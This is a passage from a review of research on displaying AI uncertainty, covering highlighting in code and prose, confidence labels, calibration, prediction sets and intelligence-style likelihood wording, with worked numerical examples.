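The programmers worked significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on improbable tokens, and they found the highlights on likely edits more useful. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlights on improbable tokens brought no significant benefit on any measure. In one task, they marked `def`, the word that begins every Python function, but not the function's name, which was wrong.

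The effect of highlighting depended on which tokens were highlighted. Programmers left 54% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged without highlights, and 35% with them. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference: programmers left 77% unchanged without highlights and 74% with them. One participant said the probability highlights were so numerous that he "completely ignored" them.

The comparison shows what highlighting could achieve with an unusually good predictor. Vasconcelos and colleagues based their edit scores on corrections to the same code that later participants saw, whereas a commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. They suggest training such a predictor on the records coding tools already keep of users' changes.

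### Marking words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether finer marks make people more careful with prose. They analysed responses from 192 American adults, after excluding 83 recruits who failed screening or attention checks. Nearly all the participants had degrees, and none had medical jobs. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Every question came with an answer prepared in advance with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

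Each participant saw one of four displays. The first had no uncertainty information, the second had a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, and the third coloured individual words by token probability. The fourth, the relation-level display, was a diagram with the main claim at its centre, the arguments for and against it around it, and an uncertainty score on each.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
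|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09* | 61.7% |
| Relations | 66.9% | 3.96* | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0%* | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Compared with showing no uncertainty, marking the uncertain words in an answer raised agreement with the AI (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 51.7% to 57.3%. People accepted more answers but did not get better at telling right ones from wrong ones. One possible reason is that marking a few words in red makes the rest of the answer look reliable, though the experiment did not test this.

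Marks on the whole answer and on relations lowered people's confidence in their own final answers by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations, respectively, which are small to moderate effects. People had probably been too confident, since their confidence averaged above 4 out of 5 while they got about a third of the questions wrong. The drop was therefore probably an improvement, though it did not lead to more correct answers.

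The relation-level diagram also reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without uncertainty information. They were also less likely to click links (odds ratio 0.42), though the paper gives conflicting averages for link clicks in this group, so the direction of that result is more reliable than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. Similarly, an interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer.

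However, less checking is not always worse. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. Much of the checking that the diagram group skipped may therefore have been on answers that did not need it. They were about as accurate as the group that searched more.

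The experiment can't isolate the effect of the size of the unit, because the word display used token probabilities while the other two used the model's stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues chose different scoring methods deliberately, since real systems also score words and arguments differently. The diagram also laid out the argument in a way that may have been persuasive by itself. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs, and a diagram with better scores might have a different effect.

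### Highlighting compared with a disclaimer

Highlighting adds visual clutter, so it is worth using only if it works better than a simpler warning. Bo and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each participant answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered once alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that it was often wrong.

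One group saw plain advice, and another saw the advice with its uncertain words in red and pink. A third saw the same reminder to verify the advice under every piece of it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved that answer. For the jars, the figures include only people who moved almost all the way to the AI's number.

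| Advice shown | LSAT: followed helpful advice | LSAT: followed unhelpful advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 47% | 32% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38%* | 30%* | 23% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 39% | 21%* |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting significantly reduced overreliance. It also appeared to make people reject helpful advice more often, but this effect was not significant. On the jars, the significant effect was that fewer people fully adopted advice that would have helped them. Under a looser definition of adoption, which counted anyone who moved more than halfway to the AI's number, neither highlighting nor the disclaimer had a significant effect.

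Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. On the LSAT questions, this ratio was 1.17 with plain advice, 1.35 with highlighting and 1.62 with the disclaimer. Only the disclaimer's improvement was significant (*p* = 0.04). On the jar task, neither highlighting nor the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly.

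These results are not enough to conclude that disclaimers work and highlights don't. The main results include 36 significance tests with no correction for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce about two p-values below 0.05. The disclaimer was also the same on good and bad advice, so it could help only by prompting people to think again. Bo and colleagues expect that effect to fade as users get used to the message. Highlighting could do more because it differs from one answer to the next. But the highlights here were based on token probabilities, which didn't help the programmers in the earlier study.

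Highlighting had other drawbacks. People spent longer on highlighted advice than on plain advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful. On the LSAT questions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly.

### Preference, trust and judgement

Do and colleagues asked people which style they liked in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer containing errors, and a source text they could assume was correct. They rated the plain answer first, then six versions that showed how well each part agreed with the source. These versions coloured every part, coloured only the low-scoring parts, or attached a number to each part, and each style was applied either by phrase or by term.

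In both experiments, participants liked colouring every phrase best. When participants in the second experiment ranked all the designs together, they ranked it significantly higher than each of the others and put numbers attached to individual terms last. One participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read.

The evidence that the favourite made checking easier is weaker. In the first experiment, participants rated its ease of checking at 4.74 on a scale from 1 to 7, significantly higher than the 4.29 for the plain answer. In the second experiment the ratings were 5.03 and 4.81, a difference that could be due to chance. Marking individual terms made checking seem easier in the first experiment but sometimes harder in the second, where there were more terms to mark.

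Trust in the AI system rose in both experiments, from 2.63 to 3.31 and from 2.75 to 3.67 for the favourite design. But the system's answer contained serious errors, affecting about half of the content in the first experiment, and participants did not have to decide which parts to believe. Their trust could have risen whether they had become better at spotting errors or merely liked the colours. Do and colleagues note that people who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust, while those who had noticed its errors raised it. The researchers interpret this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, because people who give extreme first ratings tend to give more moderate ones later.

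Do and Geyer tested judgement by giving 148 IBM employees four biographies each and asking them to decide whether a statement about each person was correct. Participants could check the person's Wikipedia page through a link. Those who read plain biographies judged 78% of statements correctly. Those who saw the false parts highlighted in orange judged 66% correctly and trusted the text about as much. The drop was not statistically significant, but highlighting showed no sign of a benefit, even though human fact-checkers had chosen what to highlight, which made the marks far more reliable than a model's own estimates would be.

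Two other groups never saw the false parts. Judgements were 86% correct when the researchers replaced those parts with a small gap marker, and 90% correct when they replaced them with vaguer statements, such as "another country" for "Paris". Both methods led to significantly more accurate judgements than highlighting did, but they require knowing which parts are false. A system that deleted text based on a poor estimate would also remove true statements, and the reader could not recover them.

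### Choosing what to display

A programmer wants to know what to change, and a patient reading about a medicine wants to know which statements may be false. Token probabilities don't measure either of these. The edit scores in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study indicated what to change, which is most likely why they outperformed token probabilities when both highlighted the same amount of text. For factual prose, the nearest equivalent is to score each claim and highlight the phrase that expresses it.

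Better-matched scores can still mislead. A model trained on users' edits learns only from the mistakes that users catch, and it also learns to flag code that they change for style. A score based on agreement with a source will be high for any claim copied accurately from that source, even if the source is unreliable. The display should therefore label the colour with what it measures, for example "not supported by the linked article" instead of "uncertain".

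A display that highlights uncertain text should also explain what the absence of a highlight means. One programmer told Vasconcelos and colleagues, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". In one of their tasks, the code added a stray zero to every result and lacked a line for a special case. The edit-based display highlighted only the zero, and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests provided. Three of the nine programmers who saw that display submitted the code with the special case still missing. A similar share did so with the other displays, so the highlight probably didn't cause the oversight. But no highlight could have prevented it, because the missing line left no text to highlight. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting a note in the margin where something is likely to be missing.

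## When showing confidence improves decisions

A confidence signal improves a decision only if it leads someone to treat likely errors differently from likely correct answers. Usually that means spending time on the doubtful answers and accepting the rest.

### A threshold for checking

Suppose that checking an answer costs *C* and always finds and fixes a mistake, while a mistake nobody catches costs *L*. An unchecked answer with confidence *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. The user should therefore accept it unchecked only when that is less than the cost of checking:

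$$(1-p)\,L < C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1-\frac{C}{L}$$

If a check takes 10 minutes and a missed error takes 100 minutes to fix, an output is worth checking when confidence in it is below 90%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two times, so it is the same for a one-hour check and an error that takes ten hours to fix.

At this threshold, System A's user checks all 1,000 answers, which takes 10,000 minutes. System B's user checks only the 400 answers marked 57.5%, which takes 4,000 minutes, and loses another 3,000 minutes to the 30 errors among the 600 answers marked 95%, for a total of 7,000 minutes.

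That saving depends on the values of the percentages. If System B displayed 99% and 92% for the same two groups, it would still rank the answers in the same order, but both figures would be above the threshold. The user would accept everything and lose 20,000 minutes to the 200 missed errors, twice the time System A's user spends. A user who had learned from experience that "92%" answers are wrong almost half the time could raise the threshold and bring the total back to 7,000 minutes.

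Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only a share *r* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *C*/(*rL*). With *r* at one half, it falls from 90% to 80%, because a poor check is worth less. System B's user would still check the 400 doubtful answers but would miss 85 of their 170 errors, and the total time lost would be 15,500 minutes.

### Confident errors and hesitant correct answers

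A program can apply a confidence threshold exactly, but people respond to confidence less precisely. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the outcome, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. On seven it was the other way round, and the other five had medium confidence. After seeing the advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label matched the outcome and by 2 points where it did not.

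Misleading labels harmed decisions both when correct advice was labelled low-confidence and when wrong advice was labelled high-confidence. For people whose first answer was wrong, the researchers divided how often they kept it by how often they switched to correct advice. This ratio was 0.53 when the advice was labelled high-confidence and 5.96 when it was labelled low-confidence, so the low-confidence label led most of them to reject correct advice. For people whose first answer was right, the researchers divided how often they switched to wrong advice by how often they kept their answer. This ratio was 0.14 with low-confidence advice and 0.46 with high-confidence advice, so more people switched when wrong advice was labelled high-confidence, though most still kept their correct answer.

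Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, 2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale. Their ratings depended much less on whether the confidence label matched the outcome (2.21 against 2.09).

Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but calibration is a property of a set of answers. A well-calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%, and each of those would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. The 20-point gain was therefore measured with every strong label being right, which no real system can offer. The experiment also had no group without labels. The fitting and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gain.

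Labels from a real model can be much less useful. In the study by Poelitz and colleagues, where people judged an AI's moves in a pattern puzzle, 69% of the hedges based on the model's own uncertainty fell on wrong moves. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so random hedging would have done nearly as well. Hedging correct moves also made people less likely to accept them. People accepted 49% of the hedged correct moves, while people who saw the same moves without hedges accepted 87%.

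*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who didn't. Each of 135 people sorted 192 noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as cat, truck and oven, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers of differing accuracy. About half saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw its confidence in every category as a shade of green. The table shows what the confidence display changed.

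| AI's accuracy compared with people's | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of switching after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Similar | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| Higher | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects are small. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without seeing the AI's confidence would be right about 64% of the time if the weakest AI showed its confidence, and about 73% if the best AI did. In every group, people's final answers were more accurate on average than their first ones, so even the weakest AI helped, but less when it showed its confidence.

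The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its confidence misled people. Their experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which may have led people to switch answers regardless of the confidence indicated by the shades of green.

### Learning to correct the signal

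If a system is always overconfident by about the same amount, an experienced user might learn to correct for this. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this idea with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, an AI said which colour was more common in a cloud of moving dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information.

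The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence varied. In the overconfident version, it was best to trust the AI only when its confidence was above about 75%. In the underconfident version, that threshold was about 25%. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
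|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials, but they had more trouble when confidence was reversed. In that group, 44% of participants were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

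Li and Steyvers model the learning with two numbers. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person treats it as a probability *v*, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Someone who took every figure literally would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. The average starting values were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, though people varied widely. A person with those values treats a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 30% as about 50%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the gap between *v* and the actual outcome.

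The conditions for learning were unusually good. The signal was informative enough for a perfect observer to be right 97% of the time, and the feedback was immediate. A chatbot user who accepts a wrong answer, by contrast, may find out weeks later or never. Even immediate feedback is not always enough. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also revealed the right answer after every photograph, and showing the weakest AI's confidence still did harm. Their participants had the harder job of weighing the AI's confidence against their own impression of the picture.

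*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) concludes that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best one for teaching people to judge for themselves. In the study, novices practised making probability judgements alongside an AI that was about 94% accurate, with its probabilities displayed in one of three ways. They were then tested without the AI.

### The AI's track record

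People who see how often an AI has been right may pay more attention to that than to its confidence in a particular case. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) asked 1,224 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. Participants saw a model's advice and confidence score, along with a claimed overall accuracy of either 60% or 90%. After 20 predictions, they learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them, and then they made 20 more.

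In this second half, everyone received the same predictions from the model, and only the figures shown with them differed. When participants disagreed with the model, those who had seen the 95% record switched to its answer more often than those who had seen 55%, by 0.75 standard deviations. Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be correct, by 0.56 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on switching.

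Twenty predictions are a short record for judging a model's accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time will get at least 19 out of 20 right about 7% of the time by luck. A user who sees such a run and stops looking at the confidence scores will miss the warnings on later errors.

The comparison put confidence scores at one disadvantage. Rechkemmer and Yin gave each participant scores that were either all below 80% or all above it, so people had little contrast to work with. A signal like System B's, which clearly separates safe answers from doubtful ones, might have done better against the track record.

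### When the person makes the same mistakes

The checking rule assumes that the user can find the right answer, but often the only alternative to the AI's answer is the user's own. Rejecting an answer marked 57.5% then helps only if the user is right on more than 57.5% of such cases. A user who replaces all 400 of System B's doubtful answers with their own, and is right on 70% of them, gets 850 correct answers out of 1,000. A user who is right on 50% gets 770, fewer than the 800 from accepting everything.

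In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then choose between their own answer and a model's. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

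Showing people the model's confidence made them more selective about relying on it. They chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who weren't shown the confidence chose it at about the same rate regardless. But final accuracy did not improve. Participants alone were right on 65% of cases and the model on 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. People's own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low, and most people already agreed with it when its confidence was high.

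Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status from it. This made no significant difference to final accuracy, perhaps because the model was only one percentage point less accurate without it. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, since each version had only nine participants. It is still plausible that people need knowledge of their own to improve on the AI's predictions, because confidence can show them which predictions are likely to be wrong but not how to correct them.

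People's confidence in their own answers can also stop them from using good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time, which was better than before but far below the AI's accuracy. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. Keeping an answer makes sense when the confidence is justified, but these participants would probably have done better if they had switched to the AI's answer more often. Adding explanations raised their confidence further but did not improve their accuracy.

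### Knowledge the score leaves out

Experts often know things the AI does not, so they should be able to add something. Even then, a perfectly calibrated confidence score can lead them astray. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational decision maker never becomes less willing to act because the AI's confidence or their own has risen. It proves that in some situations, nobody who follows this pattern can make the best decisions.

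Suppose a doctor and an AI check the same 200 scans for a disease. An old scar can raise both the doctor's suspicion and the AI's score, so when both are high, a scar is often the cause.

| Doctor's own suspicion | AI's score: 40% | AI's score: 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 60 patients are ill (13%) | 50 of 60 are ill (83%) |
| High | 32 of 40 are ill (80%) | 10 of 40 are ill (25%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40% are ill, and 60 of the 100 with a score of 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also slightly informative. The best policy is to treat only the groups at 80% and 83%, which is the right decision for 164 patients. But when suspicion is high, that means treating patients with a score of 40% and not those with a score of 60%. A doctor who expects a higher score to mean a higher risk won't do this. Such a doctor's best policy is to treat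 everyone except patients for whom suspicion is low and the score is 40%, which is the right decision for 144 patients.

The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI's score separately at each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would then report 13%, 83%, 80% or 25%, and a higher figure would always mean a higher risk. For this to work, the doctor has to record a judgement before seeing the AI's score, and the developer needs enough past cases at each confidence level.

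Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people in the United States. The tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise cities and guess incomes. As the theory assumes, the AI's score moved people's confidence in the same direction whatever they had first thought. On all four tasks, people separated the two possible answers better with the AI's help than without it. They did better than the AI on its own only when recognising cities, the task where its score and their own confidence disagreed least. For paintings, the AUROC (the measure of discrimination used earlier) was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with the AI and 0.87 for the AI alone.

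This pattern fits the theory but does not establish it, because the four tasks differ in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did not give anyone the corrected scores, and they call for an experiment that does.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set replaces the single answer and its percentage with a shortlist. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that assigns a probability to each possible answer. To build sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time, a developer does the following:

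1. Hold out some cases with known answers that the model did not see in training, for example 99 scans with confirmed diagnoses.
2. Give each case a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest of the 99. In general, for *n* cases and a coverage rate of 1 − α, this is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose that it is 0.85.
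4. For a new scan, include every diagnosis whose own score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new scan 62% for pneumonia, 21% for bronchitis and 12% for heart failure, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. If it gives pneumonia 96%, the set contains only pneumonia. A smaller set therefore indicates that the model is more confident.

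The method works because the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but a poor model will produce longer lists.

The guarantee applies to the average over many cases, not to each individual patient. Suppose the sets include the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common conditions but only 45% of 100 patients with rare ones. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, yet a patient with a rare condition is more likely than not to get a set that omits the right diagnosis. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to small sets, so a set with only one diagnosis isn't necessarily 90% reliable. At another hospital with different patients or scanners, the guarantee can fail altogether.

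### Trials of prediction sets with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered randomised trial, provides the clearest evidence of a benefit. People who received conformal sets made more accurate decisions than people who received fixed-size sets with the same coverage, meaning that both kinds of set contained the correct answer equally often. The advantage therefore came from adjusting the size of the set to each case.

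Most AI systems don't offer a fixed-size list, however. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with the AI's top answer and with its top few answers in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. On easy images, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than people shown the top answer or top few, and sometimes less accurate. The sets helped with images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. The coverage guarantee does not extend to such images, so developers can't count on the same benefit wherever the data change.

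The two trials are compatible. A shortlist adds little on easy cases, where the top answer is usually right and extra options can only distract. On hard cases, it can show the right answer to someone who will recognise it, which a percentage alone can't do.

Designers also have to decide whether people may choose an answer outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied this with 2,751 people, who performed better when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer. With the restriction, people don't have to judge when to trust the AI, which the experiments with confidence scores suggest they often do badly.

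Requiring people to choose from a set of likely answers guarantees an error whenever the set omits the right one. In an invented example, sets with 90% coverage include the right answer 90% of the time, and people pick it in 85% of those cases, so their accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. Raising coverage to 99% makes the sets larger. If people then pick the right answer in only 75% of the cases where it is included, accuracy falls to about 74%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore choose the coverage rate by measuring how well people perform with it.

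A system can improve average accuracy and still leave some people worse off than without help. A specialist who recognises a rare disease can't record it if the system has left it off the list of options. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way to limit how often this happens, and found that a tighter limit can reduce overall accuracy.

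## Presenting uncertainty to analysts, officials and clinicians

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls answering about 65%, far higher than the planners had assumed. When he then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

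### Fixed phrases for likelihood

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to tie each phrase to a number. They began with 11 phrases, but found that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second table had five phrases between certainty and impossibility, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take about 12 points. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out adding words such as "serious" to it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on getting the whole intelligence community to adopt it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from the same period that found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other expressions.

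The British and American intelligence communities now each have an official table. Britain's comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for government analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) calls it the Probability Yardstick. The American table is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)'s *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

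| UK term | UK range (approximate) | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
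| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to below 100% | Almost certain(ly), nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two tables can give the same estimate different names. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" in the British table and "unlikely" in the American one. The British ranges also have gaps between them, and an estimate of exactly 50% falls into one.

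PHIA prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55% can make a judgement look more precise than it is, and most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. It gives each phrase a fixed range so that readers understand the phrase as the analyst intended. *Part 1* (2008), a blog essay on intelligence writing, objected to an earlier American table because people don't think about these words so rigidly, regardless of official definitions. PHIA says, however, that it used academic research to match its terms as closely as possible to an average reader's understanding. Its assessments can also include the scale so that readers can look up a phrase.

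The case for expressing uncertainty in words is weaker when the judgement starts with an AI system, because the system's output is already a number. Changing 0.82 to "highly likely" loses precision, though the second digit may be meaningless if nobody has tested the system on similar cases.

### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

British and American analysts report analytical confidence as well as likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and analytical confidence is how sound and stable the grounds for that estimate are.

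A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no new report will change that, so an official has no reason to wait for one. An analyst might also give a 50% chance that a general who has just seized power will hold elections this year, based on one rumour. A single new report could move that estimate to 20% or 80%, so an official who can wait a week before acting on it has good reason to do so.

Under PHIA's guidance, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information available, how rigorously the team has examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They then add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, a hurried reader of "we have high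 confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

The word "confidence" in an AI system's output can mislead an intelligence analyst. If a model outputs 82% confidence, the analyst would call that figure a likelihood. Analytical confidence would depend on other things, such as whether anyone had tested the model on this kind of question and whether its training data resembled the case at hand.

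Likelihood and confidence are separate, but they constrain each other. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) illustrated this with two invented countries in a paper based on information up to April 2019. An analyst can say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but can't sensibly say "almost certainly" with low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. NIU found that analysts and senior readers remained confused about confidence levels even after the 2015 directive put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". A rating that hardly varies can't help readers decide which judgements to question, and the same is true of an AI that reports 80% confidence in every answer.

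### Sixteen officials and a fictional classifier

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) asked how analysts should present intelligence derived wholly or partly from AI. The study came from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned it. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the team held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials.

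They also ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies. The officials worked through an election security scenario in which they received assessments based on the output of an imaginary machine learning classifier. The researchers wanted to know how much technical detail senior officials need before they will trust an AI-based judgement in a high-stakes decision.

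The officials questioned the AI-based material much harder than they normally question other sources. All of them were uneasy about a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other intelligence to back up its output. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used the classifier's output to start an investigation and decide what to look for next, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes action.

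Participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how officials had used the system before and how its developers had trained and evaluated it. Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it, so more technical detail made the discussion less useful to some of the people it was meant to inform. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

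The exercise shows what these officials asked for, which may differ from what would improve their decisions. Everyone worked through the same scenario, and the researchers did not compare ways of presenting uncertainty or score decisions against a right answer. Hughes and colleagues also warn that people who know they are being watched may behave differently. A senior official might well demand more assurance in front of colleagues and researchers than in a rushed meeting.

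### Reducing many measures to one rating

The study's main proposal is to simplify the technical information at each step on its way to the decision maker:

1. The analyst receives detailed measures of the model's errors, together with information about where the model and its training data came from.
2. The analyst reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time.
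3. The analyst combines the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. That rating helps the analyst choose the Yardstick phrase and write the statement of analytical confidence.

The procedure is attractive because officials have little time. One interviewee said a report had gone wrong if it needed "any skill and interpretation" from its reader. But Hughes and colleagues give no formula for the two reductions, and each can remove something the official needs.

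Two hypothetical classifiers that look for social media accounts run by a foreign state are each 90% accurate on a test set of 1,000 foreign-run accounts and 1,000 genuine ones. The first misses 200 of the foreign-run accounts but never flags a genuine one, while the second catches every foreign-run account but wrongly flags 200 genuine ones.

Suppose the agency runs both classifiers on 10,000 accounts, of which 500 are foreign-run. The cautious classifier flags 400 accounts, all foreign-run. The eager one flags 2,400, of which only 500 (21%) are. An official deciding which accounts to shut down needs to know which classifier produced the list, and cannot tell from "90% accurate".

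A system that has been consistent in the past may not remain so. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine learning models deteriorated over time as new data drifted from their training data. Their study did not cover attacks on the AI systems or tampering with them. In election security, an adversary may change the accounts to escape detection, and last year's consistency is little evidence that the system would still detect them.

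The single rating also blurs the distinction between likelihood and analytical confidence, because it is an input to both. An error rate mainly affects the likelihood, while doubts about where the training data came from mainly affect analytical confidence. An official who sees only the combined result can't tell whether the model is often wrong or untested.

### A score of 0.82 and three readers

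Suppose a third classifier gives one account a score of 0.82. In tests on 1,000 foreign-run and 1,000 genuine accounts, the classifier was 90% accurate, and repeated tests gave the same result. Among the test accounts that scored between 0.80 and 0.84, 82 were foreign-run and 18 were genuine.

A data scientist can see from this that the score is well calibrated on the test data, and also knows that the developers chose the test accounts so that half were foreign-run.

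The analyst needs to estimate how common foreign-run accounts are where the classifier is now in use. Suppose earlier investigations indicate that 5% of accounts are foreign-run, or 500 in 10,000. In the tests, 8.2% of foreign-run accounts and 1.8% of genuine ones scored in this band. The analyst should therefore expect 41 foreign-run accounts (8.2% of 500) and 171 genuine ones (1.8% of 9,500) in the band. The chance that the account is foreign-run is 41 out of 212, or 19%.

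The Yardstick term for that is "highly unlikely". Someone who took 0.82 at face value would have written "highly likely", and the classifier's high accuracy and steady record would have seemed to support it. The minister could then have received the opposite of the correct judgement, expressed in standard wording.

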